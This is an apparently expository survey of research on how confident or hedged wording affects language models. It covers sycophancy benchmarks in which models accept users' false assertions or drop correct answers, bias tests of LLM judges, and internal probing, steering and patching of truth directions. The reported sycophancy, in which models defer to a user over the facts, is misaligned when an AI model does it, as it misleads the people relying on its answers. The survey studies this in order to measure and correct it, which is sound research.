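A user's assertion is a different case because the model has to decide whether to believe it. EoBench, a benchmark by Du and colleagues, tests this with 3,462 facts, each paired with a false alternative. The facts come from PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata entries on topics such as capitals, authors and genres. The researchers kept only facts with a single right answer, so that every alternative would be false. They worded each falsehood in 19 ways, which gave 65,778 assertions. Two of the 19 wordings express strong and weak confidence ("definitely" and "might be"), and the others vary grammatical form, source and tone.

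They ran 18 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and analysed 16 of them. The other two knew fewer than 10% of the facts. After each assertion the model answered the two yes/no questions described earlier. With *n*_C for the number of facts on which it followed the context (the user's assertion) and *n*_M for the number on which it kept to its memory, the context-following rate is

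$$\text{CFR} = \frac{n_C}{n_C + n_M}$$

The rate excludes inconsistent answers, such as "yes" to both questions. If a model follows the user on 300 facts, keeps to its memory on 500 and is inconsistent on 200, the rate is 300/800, or 37.5%. A hedge that turned 100 of the 300 into inconsistent answers would lower the rate to 200/700, or 28.6%, without adding any correct pairs of answers.

The researchers ranked the 19 wordings by persuasiveness within each model, averaged the ranks across models and compared the averages with 1,000 random shufflings. Six wordings ranked significantly higher than chance: child-directed speech, commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal tone, cited authority, suppositions and emotional appeals. Four ranked significantly lower: counterfactuals, reports of someone else's belief, questions and the weak stance. The strong stance did not differ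 significantly from chance.

Hedging a falsehood made models less likely to accept it than most other wordings did, but there is no comparable evidence that "definitely" made them more likely to accept it. The test could still have missed an effect of boosters, because it compares each wording with the average of a very mixed list, which includes commands and baby talk, rather than with the plain statement. Ranks also don't show the size of the differences, so a booster could raise the acceptance rate by a few points in every model and still rank in the middle.

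Every assertion in EoBench is false, so a model that follows the user less is always more accurate on this test. The test therefore cannot detect whether a model ignores users who are right.

### Users who are sure, and users who are right

In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put 42,608 factual questions to 14 open-weight models, first alone and then with a user's opinion, which was sometimes correct and sometimes not. They framed the opinion in 21 ways along eight dimensions. On the confidence dimension, the user was either "very sure" or "not very sure". Other dimensions included the user's expertise, the source of the opinion, social pressure and the stakes. They measured each dimension's effect as the gap in model accuracy between its best and worst framings.

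The three dimensions that mattered most were confidence, the source, and whether the opinion belonged to the user alone or to "we". Expertise, social pressure and authority over the model each moved accuracy by at most 0.02. Of all the framings, "not very sure" persuaded models least, whether the user was right or wrong. A listener who treats confidence as testimony would also discount hedged opinions. It is unclear whether the models discounted them by the right amount, because the invented users had no record of being right or wrong.

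Confident errors did limited harm. Presenting a wrong opinion as one that "we" hold lowered accuracy the most, by 0.29, to 0.28. The next most damaging framing, an opinion from an unnamed expert, lowered it by 0.16, so a user who was "very sure" of a wrong answer lowered it by at most that much on average. Confidence had the largest effect when the user was right and the question was hard, and the effect shrank as questions got easier. This is consistent with how the verdict margin works, since a modest shift in the margin changes the verdict only if the margin was already near zero.

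The experiment did not include a plain assertion by the user, such as "The answer is X". Its ordinary framing was "I think the answer is X", which is a mild hedge, so the results cannot show how much "very sure" adds to a plain assertion. The results also contain some noise, because even when the user named the correct answer, models switched from right to wrong on about 4.5% of the questions they had answered correctly on their own.

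*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separates the influence of a user's stance from the influence of the answer they name. A model first answers a short question, and then the user replies. The reply can ask again, agree or disagree, and it may or may not name an answer. On its first try, Qwen2.5-7B answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly and 81 incorrectly.

| The user's reply | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
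|---|---|---|
| asks again | 0 | 5 |
| agrees | 2 | 8 |
| says the answer is wrong, names nothing | 12 | 71 |
| names the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| says the answer is wrong, names the right one | 65 | 15 |
| names a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| says the answer is wrong, names a wrong one | 0 | 30 |

For short factual answers, almost all of the effect comes from the answer the user names. Adding "you are wrong" to the right answer corrected only eight more errors, and adding it to a wrong answer made the user less persuasive. Disagreeing without naming an alternative made the model abandon 71 right answers but rarely led to better ones. The difference between naming and not naming the right answer also appeared in other models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. In an excerpt of the results covering twelve combinations of model and dataset, disagreeing and naming the right answer corrected 48 to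 116 errors per 200 questions, while asking again corrected 0 to 11.

Hedging made little difference. Tran rephrased the replies in 27 everyday ways. The phrasings that named the right answer corrected 27.5% of all items on average, and "I think it's" followed by the right answer corrected 29.5%. "I think you might be off", which names no answer, corrected 4.5%. Most of these analyses were exploratory. The scoring credited any model response that contained the right answer, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. This inflated the figures, especially for Mistral.

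This seems to conflict with Seo and colleagues' finding that confidence is one of the strongest influences, but the hedges differ. Their standard wording was "I think", a very mild hedge, whereas "I am not very sure" explicitly expresses doubt. The two results also concern different effects. Naming an answer determines which answer the model may switch to, and stated confidence changes how often it switches. An experiment that compares "I'm certain it's London" with no suggestion therefore mostly measures the effect of naming London.

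### Assertive wrong answers and eighteen judges

For judges that compare two answers, the widest survey is JudgeBiasBench, from Zhou and colleagues. It tests twelve cues, of which assertiveness is one. The researchers took 500 pairs of answers with a human preference, rewrote the worse answer to sound assertive and removed assertive wording from the better one. After filtering, 351 pairs remained. Their bias sensitivity rate is the share of originally right choices that became wrong:

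$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{choices right before rewriting and wrong after}}{\text{choices right before rewriting}}$$

Each judge is a general model with a prompt, a model fine-tuned to write verdicts, or a reward model. Figures are percentages.

| Judge | Type | Right on the original pairs | Sensitivity to assertiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | general | 87.2 | 5.9 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | general | 85.2 | 9.0 |
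| o4-mini | general | 88.6 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | general | 88.3 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | general | 75.5 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | general | 70.1 | 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | general | 67.5 | 35.3 |
| JudgeLM-7B | fine-tuned | 53.0 | 26.3 |
| Selene-1-Mini (8B) | fine-tuned | 80.1 | 43.8 |
| Auto-J-13B | fine-tuned | 67.0 | 45.5 |
| Prometheus-7B v2.0 | fine-tuned | 64.1 | 68.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | reward | 86.0 | 6.3 |
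| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 8B) | reward | 85.2 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B RM | reward | 84.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Base RM | reward | 80.1 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct RM | reward | 84.1 | 20.7 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | reward | 81.8 | 21.6 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | reward | 80.1 | 28.1 |

Gaps of a point or two aren't meaningful here, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 5.9% is only about 18 choices out of 306. But the range is wide, and the models fine-tuned to judge did badly, with three of the four above 40%. Prometheus lost two thirds of its correct choices.

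The sensitivity rate counts only changes from right to wrong, so it includes random changes as well as those caused by tone. A judge that guessed at random each time would lose half of its right choices whatever the tone, so the rate for JudgeLM, whose original accuracy was near chance, is hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues also report changes from wrong to right, pooled over all the cues. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, which is a clear bias. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the counts were 384 and 291, a net loss of about 2 percentage points over 4,504 pairs, even though its overall sensitivity rate is 10.2%. The sensitivity rate therefore probably exaggerates the effect of assertiveness on the stronger judges.

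The underlying preferences also reflect people's views of general quality, not just truth, so an answer can lose for being unhelpful or badly organised. JudgeBiasBench is therefore good evidence about how judges treat assertive tone, but weaker evidence about truth judgements in particular.

### Rewarding boosters or penalising hedges

JudgeBiasBench, like the benchmark by Yin and colleagues, changes both answers at once, so it cannot distinguish a judge that rewards the assertive answer from one that penalises the other. Rewarding a cue does harm only when the cue is in the worse answer, and penalising a cue does harm only when it is in the better one. Separating the two effects requires varying one cue at a time.

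The table shows how often, in percent, each judge chose the right answer in EMBER pairs where only one answer contained a cue.

| Judge | Both plain | Right answer boosted | Wrong answer boosted | Right answer hedged | Wrong answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 67.4 | 84.1 | 46.8 | 94.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5 | 83.3 | 90.4 | 72.0 | 95.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3 | 70.4 | 81.7 | 58.0 | 90.4 |
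| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9 | 89.8 | 93.9 | 86.3 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 90.9 | 95.1 | 88.3 | 96.2 |

All five judges penalised both boosted and hedged wording. They chose the right answer less often when it was boosted and more often when the wrong answer was boosted. Hedging the right answer lowered accuracy two to three times as much as boosting it did. The judges preferred plain wording to boosted wording and boosted wording to hedged, so every judge did worst when a hedged right answer was paired with a plain wrong one. GPT-4o chose correctly in 88.3% of those pairs, and in 90.3% when the wrong answer was boosted instead of plain. A test that pairs hedged right answers only with boosted wrong ones therefore slightly understates how much hedging lowers accuracy.

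The penalty for boosters may come partly from awkward phrasing. One boosted answer in EMBER states that 5 seconds is "very confidently the same as" 5,000 milliseconds, and a judge might mark that down as bad English. More natural boosters could do better. Hedges, though, also did poorly in tests of users' assertions. The weak stance was near the bottom of the ranking in EoBench, and "not very sure" was the least persuasive framing in the study by Seo and colleagues. In the evidence so far, the effect is mainly a penalty for hedges. Teaching a judge only to distrust "definitely" would leave most of that effect in place, and would strengthen the existing penalty for boosters in judges like those in EMBER.

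### Stronger models

Within a model family, confident or hedged wording usually sways larger models less. In EMBER, hedges changed 47.4% of Llama-3-8B's verdicts on GPT-4's correct answers, but 4.2% of Llama-3-70B's. In EoBench, the larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models followed false assertions less, as did most models with instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Du and colleagues suggest that larger models have firmer knowledge with which to resist a user's claims.

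Larger or newer models are not always less affected by wording. Qwen3 assistants of every size followed false assertions at a high rate, and the 8-billion-parameter one did so 18.1% more than its version without instruction tuning. In Gemma 3, the differences between dimensions of wording grew with size, so larger models agreed with users less overall, but their agreement depended more on the wording. Seo and colleagues found that larger models abandoned fewer right answers when given a wrong opinion, but most of the gain came between 1 and 10 billion parameters. In EMBER, GPT-4o changed 19.8% of its verdicts on hedged right answers, compared with 3.2% for the older GPT-4 Turbo.

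High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a judge will resist confident wording either. JudgeBiasBench tested two reward models of the same size and family, Skywork-Reward-V2 and the Llama-3.1-8B Instruct RM. Skywork-Reward-V2 chose the right original answer 86.0% of the time and the Llama RM 84.1%, but their sensitivities to assertiveness were 6.3% and 20.7% respectively. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger and cleaner preference data behind Skywork-Reward-V2. If they are right, a judge's training data matters at least as much as its size.

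Most of these models are old by October 2026. Lukassen and colleagues compared two judges from 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They tested cues such as the order of the answers, emotional tone, invented citations and claimed majorities, but not boosters or hedges. The newer judges show almost no bias towards an answer's position. Swapping the answers changed at most 6% of their verdicts beyond chance, compared with 37% and 21% for the older two. Reactions to emotional tone and citations have not weakened. Averaged over all the tests, the cues changed verdicts 11.3 percentage points more often than chance for GPT-6.1 Sol and 8.7 points more often for GPT-4o.

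Some of the reaction to tone may be justified, because the two answers in that test differ mainly in clarity, and an emotional rewrite can make the better one less clear. Even so, one well-known bias disappeared over two years of progress while others stayed about as strong, so the penalty for hedges may remain. Claude Opus 4.6's near-perfect score on Yin and colleagues' confidence pairs is encouraging, but those pairs test common misconceptions, and a strong model can usually answer such questions without relying on tone.

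## How models represent truth and confident wording internally

Counts of changed verdicts show that wording matters, but not how a hedge or booster changes a verdict inside the model. Researchers have found some activation patterns that separate true statements from false ones, others that separate assertive texts from mild ones, and others that mark the presence of irrelevant cues in a grading prompt. None of the studies below traces the effect of a hedge or booster all the way from the prompt to a truth judgement, so this section ends with hypotheses about that path and ways to test them.

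### Finding a truth direction

A researcher can run a model on many true and false statements and record one activation for each, usually the one at the full stop. Each activation is a vector with thousands of entries. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, here "true" or "false", from the activation. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum of the entries, and its weights also form a vector. If the probe predicts accurately, this weight vector is a candidate truth direction, because activations further along it tend to belong to true statements.

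The researcher can let logistic regression choose the weights that classify best. A simpler method subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones:

$$\theta = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, applied both methods to LLaMA-13B, using plain statements such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan". Probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 92% accuracy. They also trained probes to separate likely text from unlikely text. These likelihood probes generally did poorly at separating true statements from false ones, so the truth probes were detecting more than plausibility.

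They favoured the difference of means because logistic regression can give a misleading direction. If activations also vary along another feature that is not perpendicular to truth, logistic regression tilts its weights to reduce interference from that feature. The tilted probe classifies well, but its weights no longer point along the truth direction. The difference of means avoids this problem if the other feature varies independently of truth.

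Confident wording can easily break that condition. As a simplification, let truth add a vector *t* to the activation and let a booster add a vector *c*. If a share *p* of the true statements and a share *q* of the false ones contain a booster, then

$$\theta = t + (p - q)\,c$$

Since a speaker's confidence usually carries some information, *p* will probably exceed *q* in ordinary text. The resulting probe would give higher truth scores to claims containing "definitely", and a researcher could mistake this flaw in the probe for a bias in the model. Matched pairs remove the problem. Every claim appears in both wordings, so *p* equals *q* and the second term vanishes. Subtracting the average hedged activation from the average boosted one, over the same claims, gives a confidence direction. The truth and confidence directions may still overlap, in which case a booster does move the model's representation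 of a claim along the truth direction.

A probe can show that activations contain information about truth, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers alter the activations and see whether the output changes. One way to do this, called steering, is to add or subtract a direction while the model runs. When Marks and Tegmark shifted a small group of activations along the truth direction, the models treated false statements in the prompt as true. Shifting them the other way made the models treat true statements as false. A successful intervention shows that the direction can affect the output, but not that the model normally relies on it. A large enough shift in any direction may also disrupt the output, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of a random shift of the same size.

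### Where truth directions fail to carry over

Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction for statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the one for the same statements with "not" added, and that the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were nearly opposite. They suggested that a direction learned from a narrow set of statements mixes truth with whatever else correlates with truth in that set. Training on statements together with their opposites improved the probes.

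Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the exercise at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair the wrong way round scores 0. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on affirmative sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onward, but they scored close to 0 on negated sentences between layers 4 and 10. Only probes from the middle layers onward handled both. A researcher who tested one early layer only on affirmative sentences would therefore have mistaken the probe's direction for one that tracks truth.

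The task also affects how models represent truth. Truth became readable later for arithmetic than for simple facts, and the directions transferred badly to harder problems. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities lie in a given country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82 on them, so the information about truth was present but in a different direction.

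Poulis and colleagues compared the truth direction for bare statements with the one for the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular, while directions from differently worded instructions were closely aligned with one another. A study of truth judgements should therefore look for the truth direction in prompts that ask for a judgement. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the directions with the models' answers, so it is unknown how closely either direction tracks those answers.

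Unusual wording weakens the truth signal. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typing errors, odd word order, negation and translation, and measured how improbable the resulting text was under each model. They retrained the probe on every altered set, so a low score meant that the model's representations of true and false statements had moved closer together, not just that an old probe no longer fitted. On simple statements, the probe's AUC for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began at 0.96 or higher and fell as the text became less probable. The decline also appeared on questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. The study did not test boosters or hedges, but its result suggests a confound, because "It is an indisputable fact that" might affect a verdict partly by making the sentence unusual.

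Preceding text also moves a statement along the truth direction, as it should if the text is relevant. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave models a premise followed by a hypothesis and used probes to read the hypothesis's probability. One probe on Llama-2-7B gave hypotheses that followed from the premise an average probability of 0.92 with the premise and 0.50 without it. But an unrelated premise or a string of random characters moved the probe's reading more than half as much as a relevant premise did. For probes trained without premises, irrelevant text often had about as large an effect as relevant text. So if adding "definitely" shifts a probe's reading, that is weak evidence of a reaction to confidence unless the researcher also tests the effect of adding neutral text.

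A single direction may also be too simple to describe how models represent truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* reports that the 16 models it tested do not encode truth and falsehood as mirror images, and that statements which are neither have a separate signal. Its example is "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which names invented places. An ordinary probe has to place that sentence somewhere on a line between true and false. If a booster moved a claim from "neither" to "true", the probe might show a small shift along that line and miss the change of category.

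### Assertiveness as two components

*LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components* looks for a model's internal representation of confident wording rather than of truth. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to predict human ratings of assertiveness for 645 texts from Ghafouri and colleagues' collection. They then ran the texts through the tuned model and recorded activations at each of its 16 layers. They removed directions that separated one source of texts from another, so that differences between sources would not dominate the results.

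They next measured how similar the activations were for every pair of texts and looked for the dividing line that best separated assertive texts from the rest. The separation was greatest at layers 5 and 6, with 620 texts on one side and 25 on the other. On a t-SNE plot, which places similar high-dimensional points close together on a page, the 25 assertive texts fell into two groups. The researchers labelled these "emotional" and "logical" with the help of ChatGPT summaries.

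To test the two components, the researchers removed each group's direction from the activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting assertiveness. Removing the emotional direction caused errors on most of the test texts, including all the unassertive ones. Removing the logical direction mainly affected predictions for the assertive texts in the logical group, so the model was evidently using the two directions differently.

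The study is small, with one model of 1 billion parameters and about a dozen texts per component. The t-SNE plot is not enough to show that the components are orthogonal, as the study describes them, because t-SNE does not preserve angles. The fine-tuning taught the model to rate assertiveness, so the directions may be stronger than those in an ordinary model, or different from them.

The larger gap for truth judgements is that the researchers steered the model's rating of how assertive a text sounds and never asked it whether a claim was true. They had expected to find components for certainty and persuasion, but expressions of certainty partly overlapped with the logical group and had little influence on the predictions. A direction derived from such data would mix boosters (words such as "definitely") with statistics, argument and anger, and subtracting it from a judge model's activations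 might remove the model's sensitivity to evidence. Matched pairs of texts that differ only in "definitely" or "might" would give a direction that better isolates confident wording.

### Signals from the question and from the answer

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked where the truth signal comes from when a probe reads it from a model's own answer. In one of their examples, the question is about the capital of South Carolina and the answer is Columbia. The signal could depend on the relation between "South Carolina" and "Columbia", or on something in the answer alone.

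To separate the two, they blocked attention, the mechanism by which a token takes in information from earlier tokens. They set to zero all attention from later tokens to the key words of the question, in every layer up to the one the probe reads. They called cases question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it didn't. Blocking attention to random words of the question had almost no effect.

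This test sorts the cases by the behaviour it measures, so two further tests give stronger evidence. In the first, Luo and colleagues replaced the key words of a question with those of another question, which made a correct answer wrong. The probe's prediction changed much more often in the question-anchored cases. In the second, they deleted the question and ran the model on the answer alone. Predictions in the answer-anchored cases hardly changed, so the probe must have relied on information in the answer's own text. The pattern held across 12 models and four sets of questions.

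Question-anchored cases tended to involve well-known people and places, while answer-anchored cases tended to involve obscure ones. The models answered the question-anchored cases more accurately. This fits a simple account in which a model compares an answer with what it learned in training if it learned enough, and otherwise the probe can use only cues in the answer.

A booster or hedge would be one of those cues. If the same division applies to claims written by other people, confident wording should alter the truth signal most for obscure facts. Seo and colleagues found that stated confidence had a larger effect on hard questions, which fits this prediction, but a fixed shift in the verdict margin would explain it equally well. Luo and colleagues studied answers that the model generated itself, and they didn't vary how confident those answers sounded.

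### Inside a biased judge

*Inside the Unfair Judge*, by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), is the fullest study of how irrelevant cues affect a judge's activations. They collected answers from six capable models to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and had seven judges score each answer from 1 to 10. They then added seven types of cue, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version, without changing the factual content. The table gives the average change in score for Llama-3.1-8B, with the averages for favourable versions computed from the results on the nine benchmarks.

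| Cue type | What it concerns | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | whether the answer is from a strong or weak model | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Verbosity | length | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Bandwagon | what most earlier reviewers thought | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Authority | academic citations | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Sentiment | tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| Refinement | claims about how carefully someone revised the answer | +0.78 | −0.57 |
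| Diversity | the author's social group | −0.19 | −0.94 |

Assertive wording is not among the seven types. The closest is refinement, which also signals to the judge that the answer is good without adding evidence for it. The pattern resembles the one in EMBER, in that unfavourable cues usually lower the score more than favourable ones raise it, and some apparently favourable cues lower it. Unfavourable cues clearly lowered scores in all seven judges, by 0.36 points on average for GPT-4.1 and up to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B.

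Xu and colleagues recorded the activation at the final prompt token in every layer of three of the judges, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for prompts without cues formed a tight group, and those for most prompts with cues lay far from it. Each cue type displaced the activations in its own pattern, which 3 to 5 directions could describe. The patterns became more distinct in deeper layers.

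Distance from the group shows that the model has registered the cue, but not that the cue changed the score. A classifier could tell prompts with unfavourable cues from clean ones almost perfectly (AUC about 0.97), including when the cue left the score unchanged. To find directions connected with the scores, the researchers used only pairs in which the cue had moved the score strongly, with a threshold of two points. They estimated each direction in several ways, including averaging the differences between cued and clean activations and taking the weights of a linear classifier. These two methods gave moderately similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.55 to 0.65 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle).

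They then steered the judge, for three unfavourable cue types. With *h* for the activation at one layer, *v* for the cue's direction at length 1 and α for the strength,

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive α on a clean prompt lowered the score as though the cue were present. A negative α on a prompt with the cue brought the score back close to its original value. The researchers limited the strength so that at least 93% of outputs remained valid scores and the answers largely kept their ranking.

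Two controls make this more convincing. Random directions of the same length changed the distribution of scores less than a tenth as much as the matching directions did. Directions from a different cue type had 2 to 2.5 times less effect than the matching ones, but still 2.8 to 4.5 times more than random ones. The directions therefore overlap but are not the same. If each were just an axis for "low score", swapping them should have made little difference.

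The steering varied from a strength of 2.19 at layer 7 for the refinement cue to 75.75 at layer 31 for the bandwagon cue. Layer 31 is the last or second-to-last layer of a 32-layer model, where an edit changes the score almost directly. Successful steering there is weaker evidence of how the cue normally affects the score than successful steering in the middle layers would be. Xu and colleagues therefore claim only that steering along their directions is enough to change biased scores, not that they have found the judge's natural pathway.

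Activations also helped to predict which scores would fall. A linear classifier that used only the positions of activations along the cue directions separated scores that dropped by at least one point from scores that stayed fair. Its AUC was 0.82 on three benchmarks it had not trained on, compared with about 0.63 for a language model reading the text alone. A more complex classifier did better on familiar benchmarks but reached only 0.75 on new ones. A similar monitor could flag verdicts that a booster or hedge had probably affected, but building it would require matched pairs, and these results concern quality scores rather than verdicts on truth.

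### Tracing an effect with activation patching

Steering adds an estimated direction to the model's activations, whereas activation patching copies an actual activation from one run of the model into another and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the output changes to match the run the activation came from, the information that matters was present at that token and layer.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used patching to test whether Gemma 3 27B works out its confidence in an answer when the prompt asks for a rating or has already done so by the end of the answer. They replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other trials, which dropped the rating to its lowest level. They then restored the original activation at a single token and layer. Restoring the line break right after the answer recovered part of the rating, with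 the largest effect at layer 25. Restoring the colon where the rating was due recovered nearly all of it, but only after layer 30. Restoring the token after the line break had no effect. The model apparently formed its assessment at the line break and passed it to the colon later.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the line-break activation carried confidence in the answer or the answer's content. They copied the activation from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, leaving the question and answer in place. The confidence rating fell more than it did after swaps between two high-confidence trials. Copying from a high-confidence trial into a low-confidence one raised the rating.

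The confidence in this experiment is the model's own, and the researchers verified that the answers contained no hedges. But the same procedure would work on a matched pair of runs, one with a plain prompt and one with the same prompt plus confident wording.

### Three hypotheses about confident wording

Confident wording could change a model's verdict on a claim by altering its internal truth signal. The word "definitely" would move the claim along the truth direction, and the model would then read out its verdict as usual. Schouten and colleagues found that truth directions can play this causal role. When they moved a premise's representation backwards along the truth direction in Llama-2-13B, the probability of hypotheses that followed from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points. They measured this probability with a probe, not from the model's answers.

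Alternatively, the wording could leave the truth signal unchanged and add a separate signal late, when the model forms its verdict. The cue directions of Xu and colleagues are compatible with this, because they lie away from the directions in which activations vary most with content. One result from EMBER also fits this account better than the other accounts. Most of its judges marked boosted answers down, whereas they should have rated them higher if boosters made claims seem truer. A separate signal could lower the verdict for both boosters and hedges if it represented poor style or, for hedges, a failure to commit.

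A cue could also change how much the model relies on the text instead of its memory. A booster would increase the weight of what the prompt asserts, and a hedge would decrease it. Schouten and colleagues provide the main evidence that training can shift this balance. They labelled premises as "correct" or "incorrect" and checked whether the hypothesis responded to the label or to the model's own evaluation of the premise. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version responded far more to the label. They take this to suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against its own evaluation. A change in reliance on the text can't easily explain the penalties in EMBER, though, because those judges had the correct answer in the prompt and didn't need to choose between text and memory.

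A simple test of changed reliance requires no access to activations. Write the verdict margin as

$$m = g\,k + a$$

where *k* is the support that the model's memory gives the claim, *g* is the weight on memory and *a* is the pull of the text. Take a true claim with *k* = 3 and a false one with *k* = −3. The numbers below are invented, with *g* = 1 and *a* = 0.5 for plain wording.

| Wording | Margin, true claim | Margin, false claim | Gap |
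|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.5 | −2.5 | 6 |
| Boosted, if the booster adds 1 to every margin | 4.5 | −1.5 | 6 |
| Boosted, if it halves *g* and doubles *a* | 2.5 | −0.5 | 3 |

A constant shift in the model's judgements leaves the gap between true and false claims unchanged, whether the shift enters through the truth signal or later. The gap shrinks if confident wording makes the model rely less on the truth signal. An unusual phrase that blurred the truth signal, as in the experiments by Haller and colleagues, would also shrink the gap, so the test needs a third wording with a neutral phrase that is about as improbable as the booster.

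Determining whether confident wording alters the truth signal or has its effect added later requires patching. For example, the two prompts could be "Is the following correct? The capital of France is London. Answer:" and the same prompt with "definitely" before "London". Both must name the same city because Tran found that the answer a user names has far more influence than the user's stance. A claim the model is unsure of would make a better test than this one.

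1. Run both prompts, record the activations at every layer and note the two verdict margins, say −0.5 for the plain prompt and +0.5 for the boosted one.
2. Match the tokens that follow the cue: "London", the full stop, and everything up to the final colon. The tokens before "definitely" have the same activations in both runs, because each token takes in information only from earlier ones, so copying them would change nothing.
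3. Copy the activation of one matched token at one layer from the boosted run into the plain run, and let the model finish. The share of the booster's effect that this transfers is

$$S = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{plain}}}{m_{\text{boosted}} - m_{\text{plain}}}$$

4. If the patched margin is +0.3, then *S* is 0.8. Repeat for every matched token and layer, and over many pairs, to find where the effect arises and how it travels. Copying the final colon at the last layer will always give an *S* of 1, because that activation alone determines the margin.
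5. Copy in the opposite direction, from the plain run into the boosted one, to see whether the booster's effect disappears.
6. As controls, copy between plain prompts about different claims, and between a plain prompt and one with the neutral phrase.

A full copy transfers everything that differs between the runs. To find out which part matters, let *d* be the difference between the boosted and plain activations at some token, and *u* the truth direction at length 1. The part of *d* along the truth direction, and the remainder, are

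$$d_{\text{truth}} = (d \cdot u)\,u \qquad\qquad d_{\text{rest}} = d - d_{\text{truth}}$$

The researcher adds each part separately to the plain run, at "London" or at the full stop. If the booster alters the truth signal, adding the truth part should reproduce most of the effect. If the booster's effect is added later, the truth part should have little effect and the remainder should reproduce most of it. The result depends on fitting *u* at the same layer, on prompts that ask for a verdict, with boosters equally common in true and false claims. If boosters were more common in one group, *u* would contain some of the confidence direction, and late addition would look like an altered truth signal.

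Changed reliance might also act through the truth direction, so this split can't identify it, but a further patch can. This patch replaces the activations at "France" in both the plain and the boosted run with those from a prompt about England, for which London is the right answer. The margin should rise, since the recalled fact now supports the claim. If reliance has changed, the margin should rise less in the boosted run, whereas if the shift is constant, it should rise equally in both. Repeating the patch over different bands of layers would show where the model retrieves the fact.

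| Hypothesis | Gap between true and false claims | Adding only the truth part | Correction it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered truth signal | about the same | reproduces the effect | training or an edit that acts before the truth signal forms |
| Late addition | about the same | does little | an edit near the output, or an adjustment to the margin |
| Changed reliance | smaller with a booster | may reproduce the effect | withholding the assertion, supplying evidence, or training on claims that conflict with memory |

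The influence of confident wording would be easiest to correct if the model adds the wording signal late, as it forms its verdict. A developer could remove the signal at that point, and earlier layers would still contain what the model needs to interpret a hedge. If wording instead alters the truth signal itself, the confidence and truth directions overlap, so erasing the confidence direction would also erase some information about truth. An edit would have to act on the wording signal before the two mix, and training on matched pairs might be safer.

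If confident wording changes how much the model relies on its memory, no fixed adjustment can correct for it, because the size of the error depends on what the model remembers about each claim. In the invented numbers, subtracting 2 from the margins of confidently worded claims would restore the false claim to −2.5, but it would lower the true claim to 0.5, well below its plain-wording margin of 3.5. Asking the model for its answer before showing it the assertion would avoid the conflict between the assertion and what the model remembers.

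## Correcting the bias through input and prompts

A developer who uses a model through a provider's interface usually can't retrain it or edit its activations, but can always change what it reads. The developer can remove the confidence cue by rewriting the claim in neutral words or turning it into a question. They can also leave the cue in place and add instructions, such as a warning about it or a request that the model review its first verdict. Researchers have tested warnings and self-review on confident wording. Neutral rewriting has the simplest rationale but the least direct evidence, since nobody appears to have published a test of it on boosters and hedges.

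### Rewriting the claim in neutral words

Neutral rewriting takes two calls to a model. The first call reduces an input, such as "Without any doubt, penicillin may cause a fatal allergic reaction", to its core claim. The second judges that claim without access to the original input.

1. The rewriter removes words that only signal how sure the speaker is. That leaves "Penicillin may cause a fatal allergic reaction".
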